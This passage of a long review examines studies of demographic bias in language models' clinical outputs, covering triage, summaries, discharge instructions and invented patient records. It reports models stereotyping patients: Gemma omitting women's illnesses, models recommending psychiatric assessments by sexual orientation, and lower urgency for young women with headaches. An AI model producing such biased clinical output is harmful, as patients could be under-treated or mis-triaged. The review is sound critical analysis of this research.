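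In a separate test, Yang and colleagues asked the models to predict whether each of 200 patients lived or died. All 200 had died. GPT-3.5 predicted death for 61.3% of Black patients and 56.9% of White patients. The researchers treat this as a sign of bias in favour of White patients. But because every patient had died, GPT-3.5 was more accurate for the Black patients. The gap of 4.4 points is also less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

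GPT-4's cost projections were more even than GPT-3.5's, though it still tended to project longer hospital stays for White patients. However, 29% of GPT-4's cost projections were inconclusive, compared with 16% of GPT-3.5's, so it may seem fairer partly because it gave fewer definite answers.

### Discharge instructions that hardly changed

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, found almost no difference between racial and ethnic groups in the discharge instructions that four models wrote for HIV patients. They gave each model the records of 100 hospital encounters, using each record four times and changing only the patient's race or ethnicity.

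GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B all wrote instructions that did not differ significantly between patient groups in sentiment, reading level or most common words. The only significant result was in how many names of people, places and other entities GPT-4 used (p = 0.047), and no pair of groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

Both studies can be right, partly because they set different tasks. Hanna and colleagues told the models the diagnosis, so a model couldn't diagnose the Black patient with HIV and the Asian one with tuberculosis. Discharge instructions also left GPT-3.5 little room to invent details of a patient's past, such as a safari. *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation for Healthcare-Related Tasks* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives part of the template, which covers the diagnosis,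 treatment, prognosis, follow-up and self-care.

The measures also differed. If 100 instruction sheets had 250 words each, and 8 of them contained a stereotyped sentence of ten words (Yang's readers found biased histories in 8% of cases), those sentences would make up 80 of 25,000 words, or about 0.3%. They would barely affect average sentiment or reading level, but a person reading the sheets side by side would probably notice them.

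The two versions of the Hanna study also report different results for word frequencies. The 2023 version found a highly significant difference between groups in GPT-3.5's text, while the 2025 version found none. Both versions probably analysed the same text, because some of their other GPT-3.5 statistics are identical. The later test covered only the 10 and 50 most common words, and a stereotype is more likely to show up in rarer ones.

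Neither test is reliable, because both treat every word as an independent draw. A sheet that mentions a drug once will often mention it again, which can make a chance difference look significant. Text written to a template can hide a real difference, because the common words barely vary. For GPT-3.5's ten most common words, the test statistic was 6, when independent draws would give about 27 on average. The text was much more uniform than independent draws would be, so the test could easily have missed a small difference.

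Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences and that their measures are only proxies for bias. Their result is still decent evidence that the models didn't write instructions that were noticeably colder or harder to read for any of the four groups. Reading level can reveal differences, as in a study cited by Omar and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to significantly different reading levels depending on the patient's race.

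### Drug use in invented psychiatric records

Word counts are more useful when researchers pick words that would reveal a particular stereotype. Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Clinical*, had two small open-weight models write psychiatric records for 12,960 invented British patients. The patients covered every combination of eight characteristics, including age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis, so each White British patient had Afro-Caribbean counterparts who were otherwise identical. Each model wrote four kinds of text about every patient, such as an initial assessment and a care plan.

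Llama 3.2 mentioned marijuana 25 times in the texts about White British patients and 1,189 times in those about Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many texts about Afro-Caribbean patients, because each White British patient had two Afro-Caribbean counterparts, one of them described as "first generation". Per text, Llama mentioned marijuana about 24 times as often for Afro-Caribbean patients as for White British patients, and cocaine 3.6 times as often. For Mistral, the other model, the marijuana ratio was only about 1.5.

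The stereotype was strong but rare. At most 3.4% of the 34,560 texts Llama wrote about Afro-Caribbean patients mentioned marijuana. The counts don't distinguish patients who use the drug from those who deny using it, and Llama sometimes repeated the same passage two or three times. Those problems could explain much of Mistral's small gap, but they seem unlikely to produce a 24-fold one.

Models that invent psychiatric patients can also make the opposite error and lose real differences between groups. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, collected 28,800 responses from four models simulating patients and compared them with US survey data on depression symptoms. Two models shrank the gaps between Black and White people and between Hispanic and White people, and the other two flattened or reversed them.

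The simulated patients were also too depressed overall, with about 18% reaching the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Nearly all the cases with raised scores met a basic diagnostic rule, so a clinician who read them one at a time would have had little reason to question them.

### Summaries that understated women's needs

A summary can also be unfair because of what it leaves out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' notes describing the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a local authority in London. He used Llama 3 to write a version of each note with the person's sex swapped. He excluded any pair of original and swapped notes whose sentences differed in length, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". He also removed notes that wouldn't make sense with the sex changed, such as those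 mentioning a mastectomy.

Four models then summarised both versions of every note at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. The models were Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, which date from 2019 and served as a baseline.

Gemma showed the largest differences. It used 4.7% more physical health terms and 8.1% more mental health terms in the men's summaries, although the underlying notes described the same problems. It called men's medical histories "complex" more often, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. It used "despite" more often for women, typically to describe a woman as coping despite her health problems.

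The paired summaries below show how much this could matter.

| Summary of the man's note | Summary of the woman's note |
|---|---|
| Treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall | Had "health complications" after a fall |
| Had a serious fall and broke a bone in his neck | Has a "current situation" and healthcare needs |
| Is underweight, and his doctor has told him to eat more | Has ongoing issues with inadequate food intake |
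| Lives alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package | Lives alone and is independent despite her limitations |

Rickman picked these examples to illustrate the pattern, so they aren't typical of all 617 pairs. But the last one is worrying, because the local authority allocates care by need. A manager who read only the summaries might think the man needed help urgently and the woman didn't. Rickman didn't test whether such summaries change decisions, and an in-person assessment might correct the first impression.

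Gemma mostly omitted women's illnesses rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched all the summaries from the four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of a model adding a condition that wasn't in the note. Gemma also began women's summaries more often than men's with a phrase such as "The text describes", which took up space but added no information about the woman.

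Sentiment scores alone would have been misleading here. Rickman tried three scoring tools and dropped one because it scored the original notes differently when only the person's sex changed. The other two barely agreed with each other (their correlation was 0.09), but both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. The men's summaries mention more illness, which lowers the sentiment score but makes the need for care clearer, so their lower scores don't show a bias against men.

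Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between the sexes on any of Rickman's measures. The model had an advantage, because it had also cleaned up the notes and swapped the patients' sex, so it was summarising text in its own wording. But when Rickman repeated the experiment on about 400 invented notes, he again found differences in Gemma's summaries and none in Llama 3's. Two models of similar size from the same year can evidently behave very differently, so a hospital would need to test the one it plans to use.

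The older models sometimes added different details for each sex. In one pair, BART added that a woman was making "unwise decisions" about her care but left this out for the man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which could be chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence how a professional treats that woman. Both versions of Rickman's notes used the same words, so this problem is different from stigmatising words already in a note.

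Other developers have started to use the sex-swap test. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that includes the test and uses language models to evaluate the resulting summaries. Using models makes the test faster, but they may also be biased, like the scoring tool that Rickman had to drop.

### Replies to people seeking mental health support

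*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 showed less empathy to some people who asked for help online than to others. The replies date from February 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the study illustrates how controlled and uncontrolled comparisons can produce different results.

In the controlled test, the researchers made eight versions of each of 11 Reddit posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity. Each version added either a label, such as a statement that the writer was a Black woman, or an indirect cue, such as a reference to natural hair. A classifier trained on human ratings scored the empathy of each reply. GPT-4's average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 across the eight versions, compared with 0.53 for the unaltered posts. Replies by paid human volunteers varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

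In the uncontrolled test, GPT-4 replied to real posts that the researchers had grouped by the race GPT-4 guessed for each writer. Its replies to Black writers scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy than its replies to White writers or those whose race it couldn't guess. For Asian writers, the gap was 5% to 17%. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 doesn't provide equitable care.

That conclusion goes too far, because different writers have different problems and express them differently. A post that describes a crisis may draw a warmer reply than one that asks for practical advice, whatever the writer's race. Replies varied little in the controlled test, which avoids this problem, but 11 posts are too few to rule out a small effect. The sample of real posts was also uneven, with 253 by writers GPT-4 classified as Black and only 47 by writers it classified as White.

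The prompt's instructions affected the results for real posts. With instructions to take the writer's race, gender and age into account, GPT-4 no longer showed significant gaps between racial groups. With instructions not to use that information, it still gave Black writers significantly less empathetic replies. The results were mixed for the other two models, so instructing a model to consider demographics isn't a dependable way to remove bias.

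### Doctors grading answers about palliative care

Clinicians can judge whether a difference in wording would matter to a patient, which word counts don't measure. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, asked three specialists to grade answers GPT-4o gave in July 2024 about the care of people with serious illnesses. GPT-4o had responded to 100 loaded questions, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they have a higher pain threshold, and to 84 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis, or a combination of these.

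The doctors saw bias in 33% of their ratings of answers to the loaded questions. The most common fault was failing to challenge the false premise. One question asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to a specialist, "considering pain is a natural process with aging". GPT-4o recommended a referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing. Accepting the premise is a failing, but the user supplied the stereotype, so the answer doesn't show that the model would have introduced it.

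The scenario pairs are a better test of leakage, and the doctors saw bias in 26% of their ratings of these pairs. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain. GPT-4o recommended them for both the White and the Hispanic patient. For the White patient, it also listed three suitable drugs and recommended adjusting the dose according to the patient's response. For the Hispanic patient, it left out the drugs and dosing advice, and recommended considering cultural factors and discussing any fears of addiction.

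All three doctors considered the second answer stereotyped, and two thought it could lead a doctor to withhold opioids. One wondered why it mentioned addiction for the Hispanic patient, but the White patient's answer also raised the subject, by advising a check for a history of substance use disorder. The missing advice about drugs and doses is arguably the more important difference.

The doctors mostly disagreed about which pairs were biased. At least one of them saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but two or more did so in only 15%. If three people each marked 26% of the pairs at random, the share with at least one mark would be

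$$1-(1-0.26)^3\approx 59\%,$$

and about 17% would have two or more. The doctors' judgements therefore overlapped no more than random marks would. Akhras and colleagues emphasise the 57% figure because they think an answer deserves concern if any trained clinician finds it biased. With so little agreement, however, neither that figure nor the 15% is a reliable estimate of how many pairs were biased. The doctors agreed somewhat more about the loaded questions.

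Random variation could also explain some of the differences between paired answers. When Akhras and colleagues reran the same questions in 2026, the answers stayed very similar in meaning but varied in wording, even with the temperature at zero. The doctors didn't grade these repeated answers. If they had also compared two answers about the same White patient, without knowing which pairs were repeats, the study would have shown how often they saw bias in pairs that differed only by chance.

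### Kinds of stereotype in a model's explanations

Grading by hand is slow, so some researchers use a second model to look for stereotypes. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. They made six versions of each question by adding a sentence that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. GPT-4o mini then compared each model's explanation for these versions with that model's explanation for the original question, and flagged any demographic assumption that the case didn't support.

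It raised 3,128 flags in 5,400 comparisons. The table shows the named kinds and how many flags each received.

| Kind of assumption | Flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| Disease association | 514 | 16% |
| Lifestyle | 253 | 8% |
| Mental health | 193 | 6% |
| Family history | 113 | 4% |
| Other | 1,932 | 62% |

The table omits the remaining 123 flags. Examples from other studies help explain the kinds of flag. GPT-3.5 made a disease association when it assigned HIV to the Black patient and tuberculosis to the Asian patient. Llama's references to marijuana for Afro-Caribbean patients would be a lifestyle assumption, and GPT-4's tendency to rank anxiety higher for women would be a mental health assumption. A family history assumption would be a claim that a patient's relatives had a disease when the case doesn't mention any relatives.

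The categories are useful, but the counts don't measure how common these stereotypes are. Most of the flags fell under "other", and no clinician confirmed any of them. GPT-4o mini was also one of the six models tested, so it judged its own explanations. Severity was also rated automatically, with 81.5% of the flags classed as clinically misleading and only 24 flags as clinically dangerous.

Some flags probably came from a flaw in the prompts. If a question didn't begin with the patient's age in the expected form, the software set the age to 45. One question about a young woman with double vision therefore began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answer in four of the six versions of this question. In the version with the White man, GPT-4o mini flagged the new answer, a tumour, as possibly reflecting a stereotype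 about men. A simpler explanation is that MedGemma changed its answer because the prompt was garbled.

The judge also raised an average of 5.1 flags out of 6 per question for GLM-4.7 Flash, a Chinese model. Either 85% of that model's explanations stereotyped patients, or GPT-4o mini flagged far too many of them. Purkayastha and colleagues recommend using the flags to choose which answers a clinician should review, which is sensible as long as clinicians also check some unflagged answers.

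This approach would also miss much of what Rickman found. For example, Gemma replaced a woman's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 with "health complications", a phrase that contains no claim about women that a judge could flag.

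## Emergency patients under different social labels

Emergency departments are a good place to look for stereotypes because staff make many decisions there by choosing from a short list, such as how urgently to see a patient, which tests to order and whether to admit them. A researcher can count a model's answers to these questions without grading any prose. The largest study of this kind comes from Mount Sinai, a medical school and hospital group in New York. Omar, Soffer and colleagues reported a first version in the 2024 preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, and *Nature Medicine* published a larger version in April 2025. Omar also led the systematic review of 24 bias studies.

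The published version tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The preprint also tested nine models, but on 500 cases with 23 labels, and reports results for each model.

### One case with 23 labels

For the preprint, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 vignettes, then left that model out of the test. Each vignette gave the patient's age, complaint, medical history, examination findings and vital signs. Two physicians checked 200 of the vignettes and revised fewer than 5% of them. Every model then answered four questions about each vignette, once with no label, as a control, and once with each of the 23 labels.

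The table shows the questions and how much the labels shifted the answers. The shift for one label is the difference between a model's average answer for that label and its average for the control, as a percentage of the whole scale. The researchers averaged these shifts over all the labels, ignoring their direction.

| Question | Possible answers | Smallest average shift | Largest average shift |
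|---|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the case? | Non-urgent or urgent | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Which further tests? | None, basic tests, basic imaging or advanced imaging | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) |
| Where to treat the patient? | At home, under observation, on a ward or in intensive care | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Is a mental health assessment indicated? | No or yes | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen 2 72B) |

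Much of the movement in the first three rows could be noise. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't repeat the prompts to see how much the answers vary, and a measure that ignores direction can't let chance differences cancel out. Suppose 9% of a model's urgency answers change on a plain rerun. That is 45 answers out of 500, and the changes will rarely split evenly between the two directions. The average gap from chance alone would be about

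$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\times\frac{\sqrt{45}}{500}\approx 1.1\%.$$

Seven of the nine models had an average shift of 1.4% or less on urgency. Noise alone could give an unbiased model a similar score, but it couldn't explain a shift of 25%.

Pooling the nine models gives better evidence about urgency. Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients all got urgency scores 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher than the control, which is a small but statistically significant difference. The pooled models were also more likely to recommend hospital admission for Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, unhoused and transgender patients.

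Some of the extra admissions may be reasonable. A doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital because the patient has nowhere to recover, so housing is medically relevant in a way that race usually isn't. It's harder to find such a reason for admitting more Arab patients.

The models recommended more advanced tests, such as CT and MRI scans, for high-income patients and less testing for low-income patients. The published study found the same pattern. This matches a real inequality in US health care, where richer patients get more thorough investigation. It is also the study's clearest case of a model recommending less for a disadvantaged group.

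### Mental health assessments for back pain

The labels had by far their largest effect on mental health assessments. The preprint reports that the models recommended them about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or the control, and 41% more often for unhoused patients. The published version has a much higher figure for LGBTQIA+ subgroups, six to seven times as often as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

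Those figures can be compatible if the preprint's are percentage points. A rise from 6% to 38%, for instance, is an increase of 32 points and a roughly sixfold increase. The published study also used physicians' judgements as a baseline, so its multiple describes how much more often the models recommended an assessment than physicians considered it clinically indicated. That multiple can look very large when physicians think very few patients need the assessment.

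For the preprint, two physicians reviewed only cases in which at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment after a label was added but not for the control. The physicians found no clinical reason for an assessment in those cases. One patient was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment if the patient was described as gay or lesbian, bisexual, non-binary or transgender.

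They also recommended one when the patient was labelled heterosexual. That label had this effect in four of the five example cases in the preprint, so part of the effect may come from mentioning sexuality at all. A doctor might also wonder why a note about back pain mentioned that the patient was heterosexual. The mention can't explain everything, because LGBTQIA+ patients still got more recommendations overall than heterosexual ones. But it makes heterosexual patients a better comparison for LGBTQIA+ patients than unlabelled ones, because both descriptions then include the patient's sexuality.

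The researchers also questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it recommended an assessment for a labelled patient but not for the control. In 30 of them, its explanation explicitly relied on the patient's group. It often wrote that LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people are more vulnerable to mental health problems, which doctors tend to miss. When the researchers challenged its recommendations, GPT-4o withdrew 20 of these 30 and four of the other ten.

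The preprint concludes that hidden bias is harder to correct than open bias. One group had only ten cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Models also tend to back down when a user objects, so a withdrawn recommendation isn't strong evidence that the model had recognised a mistake.

GPT-4o's explanation is right that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people, as the preprint accepts. The problem is the same as with the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented, where it turned a real difference between groups into a near-certainty about individuals. A higher rate of depression might justify asking every patient a screening question, but it doesn't justify treating a strained back as a psychiatric symptom.

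### Why more care can be a harm

In most of these results, the disadvantaged group gets more attention, which may not look like discrimination. But a patient who gets an unnecessary assessment loses time and may reasonably feel insulted, and an unnecessary admission or invasive procedure carries medical risks. Omar and colleagues add that unnecessary care costs money and could deepen mistrust between these communities and their doctors.

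A more serious danger is that a doctor will attribute a physical illness to the patient's mental state. Another example in the preprint is a 70-year-old with a history of high blood pressure and severe chest pain that spreads to the back. Those symptoms can mean a tear in the wall of the aorta, which can kill within hours. At least five models recommended a mental health assessment for this patient under labels that included Black, unhoused and transgender. The models answered a separate question about urgency, so they may well have called the case urgent too. But a busy doctor who sees the mental health recommendation may take the chest pain less seriously.

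Urgency is also relative. If a department can see only one patient now, moving someone up the queue for no medical reason makes someone else wait longer. A bias that raises one group's priority therefore lowers everyone else's, even if the model's answers about other patients don't change.

### GPT-5, a doctors' search tool and patients with dizziness

The nine models in the original study are all out of date. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced. The study used 500 vignettes, 32 labels, an unlabelled control and the same four questions. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. It rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them.

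GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. Symptoms can't determine a recommendation that is the same for every case, from a sprained ankle to a stroke. The difference between the two models may not come from the labels, though, because GPT-5 could be recommending more screening for everybody. Comparing each model's rates for labelled patients with its rate for the unlabelled control is a better way to measure a label's effect.

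*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* finds the same pattern in OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. The paper applies the four-question test to 100 cases with 20 labels. The tool's answers on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across labels, but its answers on mental health screening diverged sharply. A likely reason is that guidelines specify when chest pain is urgent, but few specify when a patient with chest pain needs a psychiatric assessment, which leaves more room for the label to influence the answer.

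Models' tendency to send marginalised patients for mental health care is not universal. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for a single complaint and found the opposite tendency. They wrote 100 invented cases of dizziness, each in a neutral version and 33 labelled ones, and asked 12 models five yes-or-no questions about each version. They ran every combination ten times, producing 2.04 million answers, and this repetition reduces much of the noise that the earlier preprint left uncontrolled.

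The models recommended mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women than for the neutral patient. The gap was 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 7.7 points for homeless patients in general. The effect of income also differed from the Mount Sinai result, with brain scans recommended 4.0 points more often for low-income patients.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* is closer to the original study. It tested ten models on patients with bowel complaints. The odds of the models recommending a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control, and 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients.

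Nobody has established why dizziness is different. Anxiety is a recognised cause of dizziness, so the models may already refer many patients without a label, which leaves room for a label to lower the rate. Models that have learned not to call a marginalised patient's symptoms psychological might then refer fewer of these patients. Whatever the reason, a developer who fixed the emergency results by making models recommend fewer assessments for these groups could make the dizziness results worse.

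Tessler and colleagues also found that the differences shrank when the vignettes included clearer diagnostic information. Tests with short, vague vignettes will therefore tend to find more bias than tests with full records.

### A small study that found no racial difference

Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, ran one of the earliest tests of triage by a language model and found no significant effect of race. They tested GPT-4 on 45 published vignettes, each with a known diagnosis and a correct triage level (emergency, non-emergency or self-care). They then added a sentence saying that the patient was Black, White, Asian or Hispanic.

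GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 44 of 45 vignettes without a racial label and all 45 with each of the four labels. It triaged 30 correctly without a label, 30 each for White and Asian patients, and 28 each for Black and Hispanic patients. Ito and colleagues suggest that race probably doesn't affect GPT-4's decisions, or affects them only slightly, but they warn that 45 vignettes can't show that it is unbiased in general.

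The study could have detected only a very large effect. For the result to be significant on an exact McNemar test, at least six answers would have to change from right to wrong, with none changing the other way. That would lower triage accuracy from 67% to 53%. GPT-4 was also inconsistent on this task, giving the same triage answer across three identical runs in only 36 of the 45 cases.

Results varied somewhat by type of case. GPT-4 recognised 13 of the 15 emergencies when the patient had no label, 11 when the patient was labelled Black, 12 when labelled White, and all 15 when labelled Asian or Hispanic. These differences are also too small to distinguish from chance.

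### Two sexes and six races

In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025), Lee, Shang and colleagues varied race and sex together in the records of real emergency patients. A fuller version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, appeared in a journal in 2026. They started with 205 patients from a public dataset, dropped those with mostly missing data, and made 12 versions of each of the remaining 190 records, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. Seven models rated each of the resulting 2,280 scenarios on the Emergency Severity Index, a US scale from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent).

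The table shows the average ratings for Black and White patients. A lower number means higher priority.

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
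| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

Race had a statistically significant effect in the first five models but not in Gemini or o3-mini. In those five, Black patients got higher priority than White patients of the same sex, which agrees with the Mount Sinai study. The largest gap in any model was between Native Hawaiian women (2.38) and White men (3.05) in GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues call this nearly a full triage level, though it is about two-thirds of one.

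In the paper's own figures, White men had the lowest priority, or tied for it, in three of the seven models. In Gemini they had the second-highest priority of the 12 groups. These figures don't support the paper's claim that White men were consistently the lowest-priority group in every model.

All 12 of GPT-4o's averages are multiples of 1/44, which suggests that they cover only 44 patients instead of 190. By the same reasoning, Claude 3 Sonnet's cover 42, Claude 3 Haiku's 60 and GPT-4o mini's 65, while those for Llama, Gemini and o3-mini are consistent with all 190. The missing patients may be those for whom a model didn't give a usable rating in every version. If so, comparisons within each model would still be fair, because all 12 groups would contain the same patients. But the models with the biggest gaps would have been judged on a different and much smaller set of patients than the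 models with no gaps, so ranking the models against each other is unsafe.

Asking a model to reason step by step reduced the gaps. In GPT-4o mini, the difference between White men and Native Hawaiian women fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant differences. But when Docking and colleagues asked it to invent cases, it heavily over-represented Black patients, so a model can assess patients from different groups evenly and still misrepresent who gets a disease.

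A model that treats patients the same regardless of social label can still triage them poorly. Of 1,000 other patients from the same hospital, o3-mini rated 43% as less urgent than the nurses had, compared with 32% for GPT-4o.

Lee and colleagues find the direction of the bias puzzling because it is the reverse of the usual inequalities in health care. They suggest that it may be a side effect of the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. This might also explain the suspicion of White men in GPT-4's output. They didn't compare a model before and after that stage, so this is a guess.

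A more recent test had a similar result. According to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), a blog post about a preprint from October 2026, researchers organised five open-weight models into teams, using four different arrangements. The teams discussed 120 real emergency cases from the Boston hospital whose records Lee and colleagues had used. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the patients as more urgent overall when the case included the word "Black". In the other three there was no difference.

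### Checking priorities against what happened next

A label that raises GPT-4o's ratings might make some of them more accurate, because the model rated far more of the hospital's patients below the nurses' rating than above it. But nurses may also be biased, so their ratings can't establish whether a changed rating is better or worse.

Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested language models on emergency patients whose later condition was known, in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and paired patients who had seemed about equally sick on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated.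 Three open-weight models had to predict which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse and should be seen first.

With only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record, such as a history of psychiatric emergencies, and checked whether the model switched to the patient who stayed stable. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports the main figures, from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail:

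| Added detail | Effect on the patient who later deteriorated |
|---|---|
| Frequent visits to the emergency department | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with some harm in every model and at both hospitals |
| Psychiatric history | Lost priority in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

Patients' outcomes make it possible to check the rankings in this study without relying on anyone's opinion. Nobody could check whether a homeless patient whom the Mount Sinai models rated as more urgent needed to be seen sooner. In this study, a model that moved a frequent visitor down put a patient who was about to get worse behind one who wasn't. In a real department, that could have delayed treatment for the person who needed it most.

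This doesn't prove that the detail is useless for prediction. A patient can deteriorate through bad luck, and a reasonable doctor will sometimes pick the wrong person. The design also counts harm when a detail lowers the sicker patient's priority, but the same detail in the other patient's record would push the model towards the right choice. Testing whether models give a psychiatric history too much weight would require comparing the mistakes it causes with those it prevents, among patients who really have such a history.

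The result for race is also compatible with the other triage studies. If a model rates Black patients as more urgent, adding the label to the sicker patient's record will tend to keep that patient first, which can't count as harm. The label could still cause harm in a waiting room if it moved a stable Black patient ahead of someone about to deteriorate. The finding is good evidence that these models don't move sick Black patients down the queue, but it doesn't show that they ignore race.

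Some of the 9.4% may come from the extra text and not from stigma. Comparing neutral and stigmatising descriptions helps separate the two effects, because both add text. The stigmatising description did more harm in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The two descriptions in each pair contain different facts, though Alexander describes them as two ways of phrasing the same idea. One pair contrasts "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". Another contrasts a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with one who injected heroin that day. The patient who injected heroin is at greater risk of an overdose or a serious infection, so a doctor would have good reason to see that patient sooner. A model that lowers that patient's priority is making a mistake, even allowing for the difference in facts.

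## Sex stereotypes in the diagnosis of headache and eating disorders

A patient's sex often changes which disease is most likely, unlike most of the social labels that shifted emergency decisions. Two experiments from 2026 tested how models use a patient's sex when the symptoms are ambiguous, one with a headache that could mean a brain tumour and the other with possible anorexia.

### The same headache at three ages

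Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, sent three models the same message from a patient, changing only the final sentence. The patient reported two weeks of constant headache that painkillers didn't relieve, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots before the eyes. These are warning signs of raised pressure inside the skull. In six versions, the final sentence gave the patient's sex and age (25, 38 or 65), and in a seventh it gave only the age, 38.

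Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 answers. Each answer had to include a diagnosis, a severity rating out of ten, and a choice between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong picked cheaper models because companies are most likely to build those into symptom checkers. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency department.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
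|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Claude sent 29 of 30 young men to the emergency department and 2 of 30 young women. Random variation between runs can't explain a gap that size. Gemini's gap at age 25 is less certain. The paper's abstract gives p < 0.001 for all three models, but its results section gives 0.011 for Gemini, which wouldn't be significant after correction for all nine comparisons between men and women. Gemini's gap at age 38 would still be significant after that correction.

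Only the 38-year-old patient was also described without a stated sex. At that age, GPT-5.4-mini sent every patient to the emergency department when no sex was stated, but 22 of 30 when the patient was a woman, so the word "woman" probably lowered the urgency. At 25, where the gaps are widest in two of the models, the results don't show whether "woman" lowered the referral rate or "man" raised it.

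### From a likely diagnosis to a lower urgency

Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is raised pressure around the brain with no identifiable cause. It can permanently damage a patient's sight, but it isn't a tumour, and doctors usually manage it in outpatient clinics. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Wong thinks this real difference leads the models to a lower urgency in three steps:

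1. The patient is a young woman, so the model names IIH as the diagnosis.
2. Having settled on IIH, the model stops considering a tumour or gives it less weight.
3. Patients with IIH usually see a specialist by appointment, so the model recommends an appointment.

The answer format may encourage this. Wong lists the diagnosis first among the answer fields and the reasoning last. A model that fills them in that order gives IIH as the diagnosis before it chooses an action, and writes its reasoning too late to change the choice.

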